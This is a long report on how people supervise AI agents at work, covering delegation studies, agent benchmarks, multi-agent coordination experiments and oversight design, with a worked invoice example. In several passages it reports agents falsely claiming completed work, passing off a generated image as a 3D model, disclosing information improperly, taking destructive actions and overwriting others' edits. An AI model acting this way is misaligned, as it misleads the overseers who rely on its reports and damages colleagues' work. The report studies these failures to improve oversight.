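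Supervision has become a large part of many people's week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publicly report both how much of their research agents perform and how well people can oversee the agents and intervene in what they do. Reporting these separately is sensible, since a company could reduce its supervision just by no longer checking the agents' work.

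### When the checking falls to someone else

In the examples so far, the person who used the agent also checked its work. In other companies, a colleague often does the checking. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes the companies as American business customers, ranging from AI startups to law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. The interviews were face to face and anonymous. The researchers chose companies for variety, so their percentages don't describe American business as a whole. The sample also would not have included companies that had tried Claude and given it up.

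虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for AI-generated text that a heavy user of AI sends to colleagues, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department or an email to the whole company. Sending it takes seconds, but each recipient may need many minutes to work out what the sender wants. One employee refused to read AI-written email and told colleagues so.

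A grenade is hard to spot in a productivity figure because the sender's output goes up, while the time colleagues lose is spread across their own jobs. The loan officers who had to apologise for a system's unexplained refusals similarly had to deal with the results of a decision they had not made. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Finding the error took someone who knew the business well enough to doubt a document that presumably looked finished.

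Software that employees make for themselves can create the same kind of burden later. A former airport operations manager built a program to track vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant built one to monitor filtration. Neither job normally involves programming, and both people learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. The programs may be excellent, since their makers know exactly what the work requires, but someone has to maintain them when the equipment changes or the maker leaves. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way, but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost.

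### Reorganising jobs, and hiding the time saved

Anthropic found that the companies often got the most value from AI when they reorganised roles and workplaces around it. This fits the hospital studies, in which Sepsis Watch depended on nurses taking on a new job. A company that buys agents but leaves everyone's duties unchanged may therefore see only part of the benefit. Interviews can't show how large that part is, because no comparable companies adopted the same tools without reorganising.

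Managers need to know how people do their jobs before they can reorganize the work, and some employees had reasons not to tell them. One executive found that staff wouldn't reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours they saved each week walking their dogs. Of the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest.

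Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, so an employee who showed the boss a more efficient method had reason to worry about the consequences. Some supervisors also used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff as soon as their efficiency fell. A company could therefore collect detailed records of how fast its staff work while they hide their best methods from it. The printers who kept PF2's database tidy at the end of the day had similarly protected their way of working from a system meant to record it.

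### Who learns to check the work

Supervising an agent well often takes experience. A security engineer in Anthropic's 2025 interviews described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. Someone with less experience might have accepted it. But there are now fewer of the usual chances to gain that experience. A senior employee said that junior colleagues asked fewer questions now that they could ask Claude, and Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires.

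Some of that fall reflects a change in what managers want. They now look for judgement and the ability to work independently, and care less about specialist knowledge because the models supply more of it. Hochstein calls the trend "unsurprising and depressing", since an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior staff. Companies may need fewer experienced checkers if models improve quickly enough, but they would be relying on that improvement to arrive before their current checkers retire.

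AI can now draft some legal documents that junior lawyers used to write, so law firms in the 58-company study have tried having juniors review the drafts alongside senior lawyers. The junior can hear which clause makes the senior suspicious and why, much as the Bakerloo line assistant learned about the service by listening to the controller. Each review takes two people's time, so a firm that counts only the hours saved on drafting will be tempted to drop the practice.

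## What controlled tests of agents measure and leave out

How much checking agents will need depends partly on how fast they improve. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that successive models attempt. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary delegation because it consists of real freelance jobs. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, and by November 2026, the best model completed 41.3%.

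### How a freelance job becomes a test

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* by recruiting 358 experienced freelancers and buying samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, each with a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One project was to make two Halloween-themed Facebook adverts, and another was to make five short animations that show off a pair of earbuds. The median job took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

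Three human evaluators compare each of the agent's results with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In 2025 this was fairly easy because most failures were basic. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and some files would not open. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

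| Agent or model | When reported | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the early rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that had up to 24 hours per project, while many of the 2025 agents had one hour. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the new results in July, put the best score at 16.1%, slightly above the center's own figure. But the models have clearly improved too. The table in Anthropic's *Claude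 Fable 5.2* lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at only 17.9%.

The center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new room. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find this out.

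### Questions that somebody has already answered

The standard prompt for the 2025 tests included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." The agents had little need to ask, because Mazeika and colleagues had made sure each brief was complete. The freelancers supplied the briefs and files after finishing the work, and the researchers asked the freelancers about anything unclear or missing.

People had done much of the articulation work before the agent started. For example, the brief for an apartment redesign mentions a door between the living room and the veranda, and points to a file of additional measurements that shows it. The original designer may have known about the door from the start or had to ask. The finished brief reads the same either way, much as the accounting file in Suchman's study looked orderly once the staff had finished with it.

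The researchers also left out jobs that require a team or a conversation with the client, such as project management and tutoring. They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work.

Other benchmarks of office work have similar limits. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index along with GDPval, which is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. In all three, the agent gets one request and hands in one result, and no task requires it to keep a company's policies, processes or strategy in mind.

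APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished projects to its folders to imitate a messy office. In February 2026 the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, where agents receive only the files they need. The mess may not explain all of the difference, because APEX-Agents also uses tasks deliberately made hard for AI models.

Brand and Burnham point out that a tidy brief is fairly realistic for freelancing, where the worker usually has little context to deal with. A client who hires a stranger has to set out the job so that a stranger can do it. The index is therefore good evidence about work that people already send to freelancers, but much weaker evidence about requests to a colleague, who would normally know what to leave unsaid. An agent that emailed the florist's new schedule to every supplier by noon would have passed a test based on the written request.

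### Two agents on one program

Programming allows a direct test of coordination, because researchers can check whether two people's changes work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded a little over a quarter of the time, while a single agent building both features succeeded nearly half the time.

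The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the new code should do. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported finishing, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not look at the first agent's copy of the code.

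Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. The most common cause, in 42% of cases, was that one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. Agents asked more questions when a run was in trouble, but asking did not fix the problem. Edits clashed in 29% of the runs that agents opened with a plan, compared with 52% of the others.

The set-up alone doesn't account for the agents' failures. These agents shared only a message channel, whereas controllers on the Bakerloo line could look up at the same diagram. But when Khatua and colleagues later gave pairs of human developers the same constraints, the developers solved nine in ten tasks, compared with three in ten for the agents. The developers may have been better programmers, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best models still failed to coordinate about half the time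 even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

A newer study, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), tests stronger models in a situation that large companies are likely to face. Two developers, unaware of each other, each send an agent to change the same code. In the paper's simplest example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants the option of descending order. A single line of code can do both, but each agent may rewrite that line to suit its own developer.

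Some pairs of requests in the study conflict in this way. In others, the two pieces of code have to exchange information in a format that both agents must get right. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers at these rates:

| Arrangement | Requests that compete for the same code | Requests that depend on a shared format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
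| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, each also given the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Taking turns worked far better for the agents than talking to each other. The arrangement is simple, but Mediratta and colleagues note that it becomes impractical when hundreds of agents are waiting to edit the same code.

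The last row suggests that the agents mostly lacked knowledge of what the other developer wanted. They could have found out by messaging each other, and they often raised the right topics, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and did not carry it through. Another explanation is that an agent with both requests could attempt the whole job itself. That would also fit the cost, which for competing requests was 2.7 times that of a single agent.

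When agents took turns, the researchers sometimes showed the second agent a history of the first one's edits. This raised the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. Judging from the transcripts, the agents seem to have compared the earlier edits with their own request and mistaken them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, they were more likely to treat the same code as part of the program and build on it. Unlike the British air traffic controllers with their coloured ink, the agents did not treat the record of changes as evidence that somebody else had a different purpose.

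### Stronger models are not always better coordinated

Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so these scores may understate what agents can do. Two other tests suggest progress in coordination may be uneven.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents with a shared memory would use it to coordinate without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 of its runs. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 also did so in all 50, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only four. In the main study, models differed mostly in whether they wrote to the memory, not in whether they read it. A low score may reflect a habit more than a lack of ability, and a line in the agent's instructions might be enough to change it. But coordination was less common in a differently designed version of the experiment, so even a perfect score may not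 carry over to another setting.

*CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan physical tasks for several agents. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks overall, compared with 63% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, and was more than twice as successful at handovers. But on tasks where the difficulty was dividing up the work, Opus 4.8 succeeded 38% of the time and Haiku 4.5 89%. OpenAI's larger and smaller models showed the same reversal. On a separate score for the quality of coordination, the larger and smaller models were almost level at dividing up work, so the larger ones may have failed for another reason. Either way, a company that upgrades its model can't assume that every kind of teamwork will improve.

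### Learning the wrong norms

An agent that adapts to its colleagues may also adopt their bad habits. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) put agents running six models into simulated offices and varied how the supervisor treated them, what their fellow agents encouraged, and what their long-term memory contained. They kept each of the 210 tasks the same across these conditions and recorded whether the agent disclosed something it shouldn't have, did something destructive, or departed from its user's request.

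In neutral surroundings, agents did at least one of these things in 27% of runs. Replacing cautious colleagues with ones who encouraged shortcuts raised the overall rate by 40 percentage points, with increases for all six models. A supportive supervisor did not prevent this. The rate of improper disclosure rose from 16.5% with no bad influences to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three.

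In the strangest result, agents whose memory was full of resentment or records of cutting corners behaved worse, by 14.5 percentage points, when they were given a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues. Luo and colleagues can't explain this with theories of human behaviour, since agents don't hold grudges as people do. A supportive workplace may therefore not correct a bad memory file, and someone at the company may have to edit or delete it.

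In Workerville, colleagues state their norms in messages that tell the agent to skip an approval or to check first, so the experiments test whether it goes along with an openly stated norm. Norms in real teams are often unstated, like the understanding that colleagues don't pass around each other's drafts, and the experiments don't test whether an agent can detect these.

If agents learn to detect silent norms, the same danger will apply. An agent that learned by watching a hospital ward might pick up the habit of scanning the copy of a patient's bar code on the doorjamb. It would need to distinguish habits that make a procedure work from habits that defeat the procedure's purpose, a distinction the nurses themselves sometimes got wrong.

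### What an AI teammate did to the other two

Most benchmarks score the agent or its output. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, Irvine, Nia Nixon and colleagues measured how working with an AI affected people. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 students worked in 33 small groups, which had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, the third member was an AI with the persona of a fellow student.

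The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The two students in each of these groups took up each other's ideas less than students in all-human groups did. On the researchers' measure of how far people built on what others had said, they averaged 0.065, compared with 0.098. This difference was there from the start of the conversation and did not grow. The students working with the AI also felt they had less status in the group.

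The researchers acknowledge that group size could account for some of the difference, since the all-human groups had three students and the groups with an AI had two. Testing pairs of students without an AI would have helped separate the effect of group size from that of the AI. The AI also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that is now old, and a better one might say less. Even so, the experiment revealed a drawback that a score for the group's final decision could have missed, much as productivity figures miss the problems caused by "Claude grenades".

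The students in each group had also not worked together as a team before. *Out of sync* (2026) partly addresses this by studying 17 student teams that kept the same members and the same AI teammate for five weeks. But the teams chatted for about ten minutes a week, less than an hour in total. Every team had an AI in one of two roles, so the study can compare the roles but can't show how the teams would have developed without an AI.

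### The AI Village

Agents have a much longer history in the AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest. It began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day. They have their own computers, a group chat, email and shared documents, and they work towards goals such as opening merchandise shops or reducing global poverty. For *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) followed the daily runs as an outside observer. She compares the Village to a field site, though it is neither a workplace nor a controlled experiment.

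After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, which it condenses when the file gets too long. Over several rounds, the file tends to keep the conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" remains after any record of what the check covered is gone, and other agents may then rely on it.

The agents have responded by writing many handover notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they don't direct new agents to the guides, and they later rediscover the same lessons. They can search the Village's history but rarely do. Kozobarich relates this to TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world in which written records made knowledge more stable only if other agents read and reworked them.

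The Village agents' failures count against the idea that agents coordinate badly in tests only because they have no shared history, since these agents have more than a year of it on record. But the evidence is one observer's account, and the models have changed over time, so some of the failures may come from models that nobody would use now. The agents also face less pressure to get things right than people in an office, where colleagues usually point out a repeated mistake.

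### Will more capable models learn to coordinate?

There are reasons for optimism besides rising scores. The human programmers in CooperBench worked under the same constraints as the agents, so agents don't need to share a room to succeed at this kind of task. The agents also sometimes coordinated well without being told how. Some agreed on exactly who would edit which lines, and others offered their partner a choice between two fully worked-out plans. Khatua and colleagues found such behaviour rare, but think that training could make it reliable. If companies started rewarding models for teamwork, progress might be as fast as it has been on freelance jobs.

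Sceptics can reply that people made those freelance jobs easier for agents by removing the coordination. An agent could score 100% on the Remote Labor Index without having to find out what a client meant. Even the tests that do involve coordination make it simpler than it is in most offices. CooperBench and the study by Mediratta and colleagues use only combinations of requests that researchers had already confirmed a single program could satisfy. When two colleagues want incompatible things, one of them has to give way, and neither test measures how well an agent handles that.

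So far, there is little sign that stronger models lose less when they share a job. In CooperBench, GPT-5's success rate fell from 48% alone to 28% in a pair, and the much weaker Qwen3-Coder's fell from 22% to 13%, a loss of about two-fifths for each. In the newer study, six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools fell from 60% to 19% on average when requests competed for the same code, about as steeply as Opus 4.8. These results cover only a year's worth of models and don't include Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Running those two on the same pairs of tasks would be an easy way to find out whether anything has changed.

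Greater capability will probably close much of the gap between agents working together, because they can put everything they need to tell each other into text. It is less likely to be enough in a human team, where people often don't say what they assume everyone knows. Two kinds of experiment could test this guess.

One test would restore what the Remote Labor Index removed. Agents would get the client's first message instead of the finished brief, and could question someone who knew the rest. If each new model did better with finished briefs but trailed by just as much with first messages, that would count heavily against the view that capability is enough. If the gap shrank with every release, sceptics could no longer attribute the high scores to somebody else having asked the questions.

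The other would compare an agent with a new remote employee. Each would join an established team with the same access to its files, chats and calls. Over several months, researchers would count the breakdowns each caused and measure the time colleagues spent on repairs. New employees also make mistakes, so a few early ones by the agent would prove nothing. But if the agent kept causing breakdowns long after the employee had learned the team's ways, even as its benchmark scores rose, the optimists would have to explain why. The sceptics would have to accept that an agent can acquire shared history if it settled in as quickly as the employee did. Members of the team would have to judge the work, because an outsider with only the written request might count the florist's email as a success.

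## How to design oversight around actual practice

Fieldwork can show a company how its staff coordinate, but the company still has to decide what an AI agent may do alone, when it must stop and ask, and who checks the result. Critics have long complained that ethnography helps little with such decisions because it describes how people work without specifying what designers should build.

### Can ethnography tell designers what to build?

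The Lancaster sociologists who studied British air traffic control acknowledged the difficulty in the title of a 1992 paper, "Faltering from ethnography to design". An issue of the newsletter *1992*, *Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley, Hughes, et al* (2020), summarises that paper and a companion written with the team's computer scientists. Controllers had rejected earlier attempts at automation, and the team suspected that those systems didn't fit how controllers divided up the work.

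Like Mackay, the team found in its fieldwork that controllers benefited from placing the paper strips themselves, so it advised against having a computer sort them by arrival time. According to the newsletter, the papers don't really propose a final design, which practitioners often find frustrating.

*From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992), a journal article from the same project, discusses the limits of ethnographers as a "bridge" between users and designers, and the conflicts of interest that come with technical change. An ethnographer can report that controllers and their managers want different things from a new system, but fieldwork can't settle who should get their way.

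In *Implications for Design*, the best-known defence of ethnography, Dourish (2006) argued that ethnography should not be judged by whether it produces recommendations. By the 2000s, papers that reported fieldwork on computer use customarily ended with a section headed "Implications for Design", and reviewers seemed to mark down papers without one. Dourish objected that this treats the ethnographer as a collector of facts. He argued that the main achievement of a good study is usually its explanation of why people work as they do, which a list of recommendations can hide, and that people always adapt technology once they have it, however good the design. He did not oppose recommendations as such, though he noted that the best one is sometimes not to build something, and he praised the Lancaster project for linking fieldwork closely to design.

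A design theorist reasonably replied in a blog post, *ethnography in hci comments on dourish* (2006), that designers study a setting to come up with something that doesn't exist yet, and have limited time to do it, while ethnographers want a deep understanding of what already exists. Jones (2006), in *Experience Models*, took a middle position, that ethnography can inform design in ways that go beyond guidelines and differ from specifying requirements. Crabtree, Rodden and colleagues (2009) examined newer kinds of ethnography that offered cultural interpretations and critiques of design, to show designers how they differed from established approaches and what the differences meant in practice. Dourish (2009) still argued that ethnography transforms design by changing how designers think about use, not by supplying better data.

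The flight strips show why the explanation matters. A designer who knows only that controllers move strips by hand might build a screen that lets them drag the strips and then rearranges them automatically. A designer who also knows that moving a strip makes the controller think about the flight would leave it where the controller put it. But the explanation doesn't show which of several screens would work best, so designers still have to build and test them. And if Dourish is right that people keep adapting technology, somebody should observe the work again after an agent is introduced.

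### Older principles for working with machines

Safety researchers have produced more direct advice about what a machine needs in order to work with people. The 2004 paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues that Hochstein applied to Anthropic's agents lists ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Today's agents meet some of them:

| What a good team player does | How far current agents do it |
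|---|---|
| Commits to keeping a shared understanding | Partly: they can ask questions, but often assume that everyone already agrees |
| Models what others intend and how they are getting on | Poorly: they rarely know that a colleague is busy with a worse problem |
| Acts predictably | Unevenly: one agent can be excellent at debugging and bad at group chat |
| Accepts direction | Largely: people can stop or redirect them |
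| Makes its own status and intentions obvious | Partly: plans and logs are available, but take time to read |
| Notices and interprets other people's signals | Only when the signals reach the software |
| Negotiates goals | Partly: they can discuss a goal with one user more easily than with a divided team |
| Plans together with others | Largely: they can draft a plan and revise it with a person |
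| Helps to manage attention | Poorly: urgent and trivial requests often sound alike |
| Helps to keep down the cost of coordination | Poorly: they can produce far more text than colleagues have time to read |

Coactive Design, a method that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. As Lindley and colleagues summarise it, joint activity requires each party to be able to see what matters about the other's work (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence it (directability). Agents do best on directability. Observability is more one-sided, because a person can open an agent's log but the agent usually can't see what the person is doing.

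These principles came from work on earlier robots and automation. They describe qualities to aim for, but not how much of each a given job needs. For example, knowing whether people are busy matters much more for an agent that interrupts an air traffic controller than for one that renames files overnight.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Much of the oversight in software development takes place before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and identified four forms of oversight:

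| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, limited the agent's autonomy and listed things it must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some simply used the default settings |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small tasks and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves | They couldn't always tell how much detail the agent needed |
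| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at the log, or noticed that a run was taking unusually long | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and correcting it midway was unreliable |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections | They hadn't written the code, and had to review it again after every correction |

Developers rarely monitored agents during a task, probably because the tasks were small and finished quickly. People who give agents longer tasks may need to monitor them more. The developers also adjusted their reviews to the stakes. One read every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer's understanding of how it worked when making decisions. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes.

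To save time when reviewing, developers took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, but interviews can't measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

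In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

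Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others find the defect. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience with agents did not. A company choosing reviewers should therefore probably look first for people who know the subject.

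A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a general warning at the start of the day will have little effect on decisions in the afternoon.

### Limiting what an agent may do

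Qadri et al. and Lindley et al. propose most of the remaining measures, based on interviews and case studies. Neither group has tested its proposals, so the case for each proposal depends on the practice it protects and on indirect evidence.

Teams can start an agent on small, checkable tasks and give it more autonomy as it succeeds, as Team Agent's users wanted. The developers who split up their tasks had a more immediate reason to keep them small, since a mistake in a small task affects fewer files. The drawback is that the agent does less at first and somebody must keep a record of its results.

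Agents also need accounts and permissions of their own. Qadri and colleagues point out that chat programs and document editors are designed as if every user were a person, who can explain an edit, take the blame for it and undo it. A separate account lets colleagues see at once that an agent made a change, much as coloured ink identified the author of a change on a flight strip. It can also enforce a division of duties, for instance by letting an agent prepare a payment but not release it. Separate accounts and permissions require more administration, however, and block some work. Restricted material can also still reach an agent by another route, as when Anthropic's agent reached items from a closed hub through Slack messages. If a team shares one agent account, the account name alone doesn't show who asked for a change.

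### Marking and undoing an agent's work

When Team Agent made a string of mistaken edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to find and reverse them all. Qadri and colleagues recommend distinct visual marks for whatever an agent does, and a simple way to undo a whole series of its actions. In the Assembly, the shared repository at Microsoft Research, some agents wrapped their additions in markers and linked each to an item in a ledger. Lindley and colleagues say this reduced the risk of AI-written text slipping in without review, though they didn't measure by how much.

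Marks protect people's ability to notice and question a colleague's change, but they add clutter and don't explain why the change was made. The missing explanation also matters when other agents read the record. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, showing a second agent the history of the first one's edits doubled how often it overwrote them. A mark that also names the request behind the edit might prevent this.

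An email can't be undone once a supplier has read it. For messages and payments, the closest substitute for an undo button is a delay before sending, during which anyone who spots a problem can stop them. If the agent had held the email to the florist for half an hour, the coordinator's colleague would have had a chance to finish his phone call before it went out, although he would still have needed to know that the email was waiting.

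### Asking for attention at the right moment

An agent could show how urgent a request is, as the planning controllers in Paris did with paper strips, by stating what will happen if nobody answers, when, and whether anyone can reverse it. Software could then sort the requests from many agents into one list. Neither the ten challenges nor the complaints from Anthropic's engineers include a tested version of this idea. The main danger is that a wrong label could put a serious problem at the bottom of the list, where it may be harder to notice than in an unsorted pile. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably also misjudge its urgency, so the ranking should rely on facts such as the sum of money involved, not the agent's confidence.

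Some steps are worth checking even if the agent detects no problem. Besides steps that are hard to reverse, Lindley and colleagues point to steps that pass responsibility to someone else or commit the team to one interpretation of something still uncertain. Checking these steps preserves the pause an experienced person takes to assess the situation before going ahead.

Some related evidence supports this. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a problem before or while they get an AI's help. These functions reduced people's reliance on bad advice but took more effort. That effort is a good reason to use them sparingly, since people who face one every few minutes will learn to click through them.

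### Handing over the reasons

Because the scientific team at Microsoft often lost the reasons behind an agent's work at handovers, Lindley and colleagues conclude that a good handover must give the next person a workable basis for acting, which takes more than transferring files. Following their analysis, a handover note from an agent could cover:

- the request, and who made it
- what has changed since then
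- the reasons for any choice that somebody might question, and the alternatives the agent rejected
- what is still uncertain
- who needs to check which part

The note should be short. Writing and reading reasons takes time, so Lindley and colleagues advise recording only the reasons a later reader would need in order to assess the decision.

An agent's reasons also need evidence, because its explanations can be convincing but wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that this happened about 10% of the time. The note should link each reason to the message or document it came from. The person taking over should also do something with the note, such as telling the agent what they think the next step is and why, much as controllers in Paris handled the strips when they took over a position.

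### Someone to answer for the result

Qadri and colleagues want organisations to make clear who is responsible for what an agent does in a shared workspace. In Paris, paper strips showed who was responsible for which aircraft. But when several people give an agent instructions, each may assume that another is watching it. Naming one person removes that ambiguity and takes almost no effort. A chart of responsibilities helped the hospital team in Boston.

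Naming someone as responsible for an agent's work can become a way of blaming a person who had no real control over it. The named person needs the authority to stop the agent, enough knowledge to judge its work, and enough time to review it.

Time is also a weak point in legal requirements for oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An agent that pays routine invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants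 probably would.

Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize rules like these for assuming oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. Suppose a reviewer needs 10.8 minutes for each result, the average for the programming tasks in which people fixed a silent defect. They could check 44 results in an eight-hour day without a break. If they were sent 200, they would have 2.4 minutes for each, and their employer could still truthfully report that a person had reviewed every one. A more informative test would be to plant known mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

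### An agent that pays suppliers

A hypothetical company wants an AI agent to handle its 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The written procedure is to match each invoice with the order and the delivery note, check the price and tax, and pay by the due date. Before setting up the agent, somebody sits with the accounts clerks for several weeks, including the busy days at the end of the month, and lists what they do that the procedure doesn't mention:

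| What a clerk did | Why the agent might miss it | Where to put the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Phoned a supplier on its usual number when an invoice gave new bank details | A forged invoice can look perfect | The agent cannot change bank details, and a clerk makes the call |
| Held a payment after hearing warehouse staff complain about damaged goods | The delivery note shows only that the goods arrived | Anyone in the warehouse can put a hold on an order |
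| Asked a project manager whether a contractor had finished | Services have no delivery note | The agent asks the manager and waits for an answer |
| Recognised an old bill that had come back with a new number | The two invoice numbers don't match | The agent flags similar amounts from the same supplier, and a clerk decides |
| Always paid one small supplier early | Nothing in the file explains it | The clerks and their manager decide whether this should be a rule |

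The company could have a clerk approve every payment, or it could rank the invoices and have a clerk check all those in the first two groups and a random tenth of the routine ones. The agent would prepare the routine payments, and the payment system would release them at the end of the day unless somebody stopped them. The figures below are assumptions. They allow 15 minutes for an urgent case that needs a phone call and six minutes for any other check.

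| Work each month | Invoices | Hours if a clerk approves everything | Hours with ranked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent: new bank details, disputed goods or very large sums | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Unclear: unfinished services, mismatches or possible duplicates | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| Routine | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| Reviewing the ranking rules with the warehouse and managers | None | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 107.5 | 39.5 |

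Ranking saves 68 hours a month, but it lets more serious mistakes through. Suppose ten invoices a month contain a serious mistake, and a careful check catches 80% of the mistakes it covers. If the clerks had 107.5 hours to check every invoice before approving it, they would catch eight of the ten on average. If the ranking puts eight of the ten in the first two groups, they would catch between six and seven on average. The company would have to decide whether saving 68 hours a month is worth missing one or two more serious mistakes.

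If the company has only 40 hours, approving everything would leave 2.4 minutes for each invoice. If such hurried checks catch only 40% of mistakes, the clerks would find four of the ten, fewer than with ranking. But if the ranking were no better than chance, the first two groups would contain only two of the ten mistakes, and the clerks would catch about two in total. On these assumptions, ranking is the better choice only if at least five of the ten mistakes are in the first two groups.

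The random sample will rarely catch a particular mistake, but it is worth its eight hours because, over several months, it shows what kinds of mistake the ranking overlooks. The weeks of observation help in the same way. Without them, the company might not have known to treat a contractor's invoice as unclear.

### When to change the work instead

Observation shows what people do, which is not always what they should do. Nurses who scanned a copied bar code had good reasons, but they also disabled a safety check. The clerk who pays one small supplier early may be keeping a vital supplier in business or doing a friend a favour, and suppliers who don't know the clerk have to wait either way. An agent that learned this habit from past payments would apply it more consistently and make it look like company policy. Someone therefore has to decide whether to keep each unstated check, turn it into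 a written rule, replace it or drop it.

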